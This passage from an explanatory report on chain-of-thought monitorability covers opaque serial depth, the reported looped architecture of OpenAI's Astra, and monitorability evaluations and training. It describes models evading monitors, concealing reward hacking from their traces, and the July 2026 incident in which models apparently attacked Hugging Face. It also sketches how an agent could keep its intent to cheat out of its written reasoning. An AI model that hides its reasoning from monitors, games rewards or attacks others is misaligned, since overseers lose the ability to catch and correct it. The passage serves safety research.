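Here $h$ is the original state, $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average state. Always guessing the average gives 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so a description of hundreds of tokens leaves 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained. The missing part could be small but important for what the model does next.

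This reward does not require the description to be readable. In some early runs, the verbalizer's text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. This is perhaps the clearest example of discrete symbols carrying information without being legible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude and penalizing it for moving too far from its starting point. In the finished systems, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

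The descriptions helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. They suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker long before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. In seven of 16 evaluations, the descriptions also indicated in more than 5 percent of transcripts that Claude suspected a test, although its text never mentioned one.

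Individual claims are much less reliable. The verbalizer often produces false details, such as quotations that do not appear in the text, and further training did not reduce the rate of false claims. Broad themes and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more reliable. These findings come from comparing the descriptions with the text the model had read. The intermediate steps of latent reasoning would have no such text, so false details would be harder to catch.

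Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not test the method on long latent reasoning, where describing 1,000 steps at 500 tokens per state would take half a million tokens. Redwood Research doubts that tools for reading hidden states can fully replace a readable chain of thought and expects these tools to become less effective as models grow. The results for Claude are mixed on this point. Of the three models tested, Opus 4.6 had the least accurate reconstructions, but its descriptions were the most informative on four of five tests.

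## How much can current models reason between tokens, and are their traces still monitorable?

Developers can manage without tools for reading hidden states if their models cannot reason much before they write. A standard transformer's depth limits how much it can reason before writing, regardless of noise. This limit is much of the reason people hope dangerous plans will show up in text, but deeper or looped models weaken it. Error correction is a separate reason to expect models to write out their reasoning, and it could still apply without the depth limit.

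### Two reasons to write things down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organizations, sets out the depth argument. A transformer can feed results back to its first layer only as tokens, so a chain of dependent steps longer than its stack of layers has to pass through the trace. The paper concludes that on hard enough tasks, "Transformers must use chain of thought as a form of working memory".

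Suppose a task takes 300 steps in a fixed order and one forward pass can do 20 of them. The model needs 15 passes, so it has to write at least 14 intermediate results before the answer. A model with twice the depth needs eight passes and seven intermediate results. A model with enough depth for all 300 steps needs to write only the answer.

Error correction gives different numbers for the same task. Suppose each hidden step adds independent noise with variance 1, earlier errors keep their size, and the state can tolerate a total variance of 50. The model then has to restore its state every 50 steps, even if it could run more, so a 300-step task needs five restorations. If better training halves the typical error, the variance per step falls to a quarter, so the model can run 200 steps before restoring its state and the task needs only one restoration.

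Both arguments therefore predict that better models will write less on a given task, so a decline in writing is not evidence for one over the other. They differ in what causes the decline and in where it ends:

| Change to the model | Prediction if depth forces writing | Prediction if error forces writing |
|---|---|---|
| More layers or loops, same error per step | Less writing | Less writing, until hidden errors exceed the margin |
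| Smaller errors, same depth | Same minimum amount of writing | Longer stretches between restorations |
| Unlimited hidden steps | No writing before the answer | Tokens, or some other way to restore the state |

The last row matters most for safety. If developers adopt designs that can run hidden steps indefinitely, the depth argument gives no reason to expect readable reasoning, and only the error-correction argument would remain. But text would then have to compete with learned codes and self-stabilizing loops as a way to correct errors.

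Both arguments are about the reasoning a model has to write out. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from propensity, a model's tendency to write out reasoning it could have done silently. When models cheat or sabotage a task, they have often written openly about it in their traces, but it is unclear how much of this they had to write. Whatever came only from propensity could disappear without any change in architecture. Some harmful actions may also need little reasoning, and neither argument applies to those.

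### Counting the steps nobody can read

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes the depth argument quantitative. It breaks a model's computation into simple operations with at most two inputs each, such as an addition or a multiplication. Depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before it, so operations that can run at the same time count once. A readable token ends a chain, and the length of the longest remaining chain is the opaque serial depth.

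For example, a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of 9. The first hidden layer has a depth of 2 because it multiplies and then applies a simple nonlinear function. The second has a depth of 4 because each unit multiplies, sums four products in pairs over two rounds, and applies the nonlinear function. The output has a depth of 3 because it multiplies and sums in the same way but skips the nonlinear function.

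By this count, the depth of Google's Gemma 3 models ranges from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters but is only 2.6 times as deep. These depths are upper limits, because finding the shallowest circuit that computes the same function is generally intractable.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer. This is the paper with Redwood Research's criteria for what counts as readable text. For $L$ layers, a hidden state of $d$ numbers and a context of $S$ tokens, the depth is about

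$$D \approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr)$$

where the brackets round up. The logarithms appear because adding $n$ numbers in pairs takes $\log_2 n$ rounds. Each layer has four large sums over roughly the width of the model, plus one in attention over all earlier positions. Of the remaining 17 operations, 7 come from a sum over the 128 numbers in a typical attention head and 2 from a part of the layer that is four times as wide as the rest. Smaller operations make up the other 8.

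With 64 layers, a width of 8,192 ($2^{13}$) and a context of 131,072 tokens ($2^{17}$), the formula gives

$$64 \times (52 + 17 + 17) = 5{,}504$$

Different changes to this model have very different effects:

| Version | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Original | 5,504 |
| Twice the context | 5,568 |
| Twice the width | 5,760 |
| 16 of the 64 layers run twice | 6,880 |
| All layers run twice | 11,008 |
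| Original, after writing 1,000 tokens | 5,504 |
| Fully latent reasoning for 1,000 steps | 5,504,000 |

Making a transformer wider or giving it a longer context hardly changes its depth. Written reasoning of any length adds nothing, because each token ends the chain. Sheffield and colleagues found no open chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000, and four latent steps would put the example model above that. So the measure clearly separates today's transformers from models that reason at length in hidden states. It separates them less clearly from looped models, because running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as 120 ordinary layers.

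Some designs fall in between, using recurrent layers that pass a state from each token to the next at the same level of the network. The longest chain of calculations can then grow with the length of the text as well as with the number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues say Kimi K3 has a higher depth per layer because it uses these layers, which they find somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scores high, but they attribute this to a flaw in their definition, which counts a long series of very small calculations in full.

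Depths from different sources are hard to compare. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers and a width of 1,152, so the formula gives it a depth of about 2,000. That is less than half the figure from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, because the two papers allow different basic operations. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of the depth of a publicly known model, computed the same way.

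Opaque depth also doesn't measure how well a model uses its layers, and it doesn't account for rounding. A looped model that rounded its state to private codes after every loop would have the same opaque depth as one that passed the state on unchanged, because nobody can read the codes. Opaque depth therefore can't show whether discretization keeps reasoning accurate.

### What is known about Astra

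In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, its next model. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a looped transformer in part of the architecture. According to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said the news could be the biggest setback yet for AI safety if it was accurate. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

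Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered within hours. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes his statement that the computation graph depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers also said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki still expected monitoring to become harder, for reasons that did not depend on architecture, and promised more details of the design later.

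Pachocki also co-wrote the position paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish monitorability results and consider them before adopting a new architecture. Constantin (2026) adds in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, under the EU's code of practice, developers file such reports with the AI Office.

The public claims about Astra have different standing:

| Claim | Standing |
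|---|---|
| Astra runs some layers more than once per token | Press report. OpenAI's replies imply limited use |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Stated by Pachocki |
| Its traces are less monitorable than those of earlier models | Stated in OpenAI's system card |
| The architecture caused the drop in monitorability | Not established |

In November and December, writers on the subject still treated the looping as reported rather than settled. Pachocki's statement fits several designs, including one with no loops and one that runs every layer of a GPT-4-sized stack twice. It also allows a larger jump in depth from OpenAI's previous models than it seems to. If those models had only two thirds of GPT-4's depth and Astra has twice GPT-4's, Astra is three times as deep as they were. Sheffield and colleagues consider a twofold or threefold increase possible.

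That would be tiny compared with latent reasoning over a thousand steps, but large by the standards of ordinary transformers. Open models have barely become deeper since GPT-4, except for the recent Kimi K3, and Sheffield and colleagues estimate that even doubling depth through loops would equal years of normal growth.

Critics mostly worried that other companies might take looping further. Several experts told Kahn that it might not make Astra itself much harder to monitor but could become normal practice. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with technical specifications. Lower computing costs are one reason to expect other companies to adopt looping. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. But in *Looping Beyond Twice*, fewer loops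 worked best with computation held equal, so the real savings may be smaller.

A model can loop within each forward pass and still write a full chain of thought, one token per pass, contrary to Kahn's claim that a looped model's only natural-language output is its final answer. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architectures, makes this point and adds that extra loops do the same thing as extra layers. A model that computes more per token may need fewer tokens, but that is also true of any larger model. The comparison with layers seems right for one or two extra loops, though a developer can add loops, unlike layers, without adding parameters, and some looped models can vary the number of loops from one problem to the next.

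OpenAI's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, gives the firmest evidence that monitorability has fallen. In OpenAI's standard evaluations, Astra's trace contains incriminating information less often than earlier models' traces did when the model misbehaves. OpenAI also found that Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that told the model to do so. It saw no sign of reasoning concealed inside unrelated text, and suggested that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The depth argument predicts this pattern, since a model can finish those tasks without writing out its reasoning.

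### What a model can do without a trace

Researchers can also measure hidden reasoning directly by making a model answer without a chain of thought. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) tested several OpenAI models this way and checked that each had used zero reasoning tokens. It measured each model's 50 percent success horizon, roughly the task size at which the model starts to fail half the time. Astra's horizon was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times that of GPT-4.

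MBaert concludes that depth, however OpenAI defines it, is a poor proxy for what a model can do silently. A sevenfold longer horizon at no more than twice the depth does suggest this, but the two figures are compatible because a task's size need not grow in proportion to the depth it requires. For example, adding 64 numbers in pairs takes six rounds, and adding 4,096 takes only twelve. Better training can also fit more useful work into the same number of layers. So the result doesn't prove that Astra loops or contradict Pachocki.

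The title of MBaert's post refers to a more specific weakness in the depth argument, which relies on a layer being able to read only what earlier positions computed below it. If a looped model used one cache for all its loops and kept only the last loop's results, the first loop at a new position could read the last loop's results from an earlier position. Hidden information could then pass from the last loop back to the first without becoming a token, and the longest opaque chain could grow with every token written. Multiplying layers by loops would miss this path, which a full calculation of opaque depth would include.

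OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) is a broader study that examines two proxies for monitorability, namely a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought and its ability to control what its trace contains. It found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as does lower perplexity in the base model (the model after pretraining). A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

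Lower perplexity probably helps because human writers skip steps, and a model learns to do those steps internally as it gets better at predicting what follows them. For example, to predict the number after "17 × 6 + 8 =", a model has to do the multiplication and the addition before it writes anything.

Pretraining aims to reduce perplexity, so if this finding holds up, models will need to write out less of their reasoning even if no company ever adopts loops. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that base models' perplexity correlates strongly with how well the finished models reason without writing, and asks all leading companies to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. The correlation alone would be weak evidence that perplexity matters, since newer models are better at almost everything,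 but OpenAI also names perplexity as a cause.

A model with lower perplexity has fewer learned flaws, and those flaws are most of the noise in the error-correction argument. If the errors in each hidden step also shrink, the model can take more of these steps before it has to restore its state. Better pretraining may therefore weaken both reasons for a model to write out its reasoning, though nobody has measured how quickly it reduces errors over a long hidden chain.

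### Measuring what a trace gives away

A model that needs to write may still leave out what a monitor is looking for. In December 2025, OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper that tests this with another language model as the monitor. The suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), and they come in three types:

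- **Intervention.** The researchers change one thing, for example by adding a hint to a question, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The monitor has to tell from the trace whether the hint had an effect.
- **Process.** A problem has a few possible methods of solution, and the monitor has to identify the one the model used.
- **Outcome property.** The monitor has to decide whether the model's work has some property, such as a piece of code that cheats on its tests.

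The score multiplies the monitor's success on positive cases by its success on negative ones:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor that catches 90 percent of the cheating and clears 80 percent of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. The main results used GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort as the monitor.

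Monitorability improved as models wrote longer traces. The researchers ran the same evaluations at several levels of reasoning effort, so differences between tasks can't explain the effect. The paper reports that a developer can get similar ability and better monitorability by running a smaller model at higher effort instead of a larger one at low effort, but this takes more compute. It also found that monitors do better when they can ask the model follow-up questions and read the reasoning behind its replies.

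OpenAI found that monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did far worse than those that read the trace. The larger reinforcement learning runs it examined had not materially reduced monitorability at the time.

These scores are noisy because a model may change its answer by chance in an intervention test, and the monitor then fails to find an influence that never existed. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets along with a correction for this problem, which they call cross-fit filtering. Cross-fitting generally uses one set of samples to pick the cases where the intervention seems to matter and a separate set to measure the effect. Otherwise the selection would favour cases that looked important by luck.

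It is difficult to test directly whether a model would deceive its monitor, because current models seem to have no reason to try. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, from March 2026, tests the simpler question of whether models can control their traces at all. The researchers gave models real tasks with explicit instructions about what may or may not appear in the trace, and counted how often the models complied. Models usually struggled to do so. OpenAI reports that larger models had better control, and that control got worse with longer reasoning and more post-training.

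This was encouraging because it suggested that training models to reason at length also makes it harder for them to control their traces. That conclusion is weakened by OpenAI's November study, which found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. The results don't strictly conflict, since the November study only shows what can happen, but the earlier trend no longer looks reliable.

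It may not have held across companies even in March. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its trace better than any current model, and that nobody noticed when it was released because the test did not yet exist.

Low control is also hard to interpret. A model that cannot keep a word out of its trace may need that word for the calculation, or it may just be bad at following instructions while it reasons. Only the first explanation would show that the calculation depends on the trace.

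Overall, monitoring is weakening in 2026. OpenAI concluded in November that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent, though it called both of the proxies it used imperfect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, reached a similar view from its own data in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). It found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than it had expected. The paper's definition of monitorability is broader than the legibility of traces, because it covers whether a monitor can catch an agent by any means, including through its actions.

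### Training traces to be informative

Developers could try to reverse this trend by rewarding models in training for traces that look good, but a model may then learn to leave the bad parts out. The safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the reward depended partly on the trace. Signs of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, rose by 26 percent in relative terms, while words associated with it fell by 61 percent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent over the run. In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the trace, mentions of hacks stayed roughly constant.

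An alternative is to reward traces for being informative, whatever they reveal. The measure comes from information theory. If $C$ is the trace and $Y$ is the model's output, their mutual information is

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before reading the trace and $H(Y \mid C)$ is what remains afterwards. Suppose a model approves half of all requests and refuses the other half, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If the trace lets a reader predict the decision with 90 percent confidence, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the trace has nothing to do with the decision, it is zero.

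*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker et al., 2026) shows that monitoring requires some mutual information between a trace and the output, but that this is not sufficient because the monitor may be unable to extract the information. For example, a trace written in private symbols could determine the output exactly and still be useless to a reader.

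In a follow-up paper from October 2026, the same researchers and two colleagues used mutual information as a reward in an extra final stage of training. Bakker and Anwar (2026) summarize the results in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. The reward needs neither labelled examples of misbehaviour nor a monitor, so the model isn't directly trained to satisfy one. The researchers first applied it to three models whose traces had deliberately been made less monitorable, by compressing the traces, by training against a monitor, or by training on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models whose traces had not been degraded, the extra training made unsafe responses easier for monitors to predict and made the final answer depend more on the trace.

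This is promising, but a trace can predict the output without explaining it. If a model ended every trace with "I will approve this request", the mutual information between trace and output would be very high, but the trace could still omit the reason for the decision. The answer also came to depend more on the trace, which suggests that the training did more than add such announcements. It is still unclear whether the method works on the largest models, or on a model that can do most of the task without writing out its reasoning.

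### When only some steps are written

None of these measurements tests error correction. Opaque depth measures how many operations a model can run in sequence, not how accurate they are. Tests without a chain of thought measure how much a model can do before it writes, but a failure could come from either a lack of depth or accumulated error. Monitorability scores measure whether text predicts behaviour, but a model could write such text out of habit. The finding that longer traces are more monitorable can also be explained without error correction, since longer traces contain more evidence.

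Astra comes closest to providing relevant evidence. If it does loop, its results without a trace suggest that errors do not cancel the benefit of somewhat more depth. But the error-correction argument's strong prediction is about hundreds or thousands of hidden passes, and Astra's total depth is at most twice GPT-4's.

If the argument is correct and future models reason mostly in hidden states, writing an occasional token to restore accuracy (as VITAL does for efficiency), those tokens would limit opaque depth less than one might expect. For example, if the 64-layer model from the formula takes 1,000 reasoning steps and writes a token at every fifth one, or 200 in all, at most four latent steps separate consecutive written tokens. The longest opaque chain might therefore seem to be about five passes, or 27,520 operations.

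But later positions can still read the cached results of the latent steps, so a hidden intermediate result can bypass the written token through attention and enter the next run of latent steps. The chain then extends through all 800 latent steps, with a depth of about 4.4 million. To prevent this, a developer would have to stop the model from reading these cached results after each written token, and the model would lose whatever it had not written down.

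How much a monitor loses also depends on which steps the model writes down. Suppose three steps in a long plan would reveal that the model means to cheat, and the model writes down a random fifth of its steps. The chance that at least one of the three appears in the text is 49 percent. If the monitor needs at least two of them to be confident, its chance of seeing enough is 10 percent. If the model writes down half of its steps, these chances rise to 88 and 50 percent.

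The parts of its reasoning that a model writes down would probably not be a random selection, and error correction gives a reason to expect a selection that makes monitoring harder. A model gains most from writing down things that a small error would ruin, such as a long number, a file name or a line of code. An intention needs much less precision. Whether to cheat is a single bit, and a continuous state can hold one bit for a very long time if the margin is wide. The earlier calculation gave about a billion steps for a state six standard deviations from the boundary. An agent that moves money to the wrong account might therefore write down the amount and the account number, but never its reason for choosing that account.

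A monitor that saw only those fragments would be close to one that sees only actions, and OpenAI found that action-only monitors do far worse. Investigators would also lose evidence. After several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own in July 2026, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.
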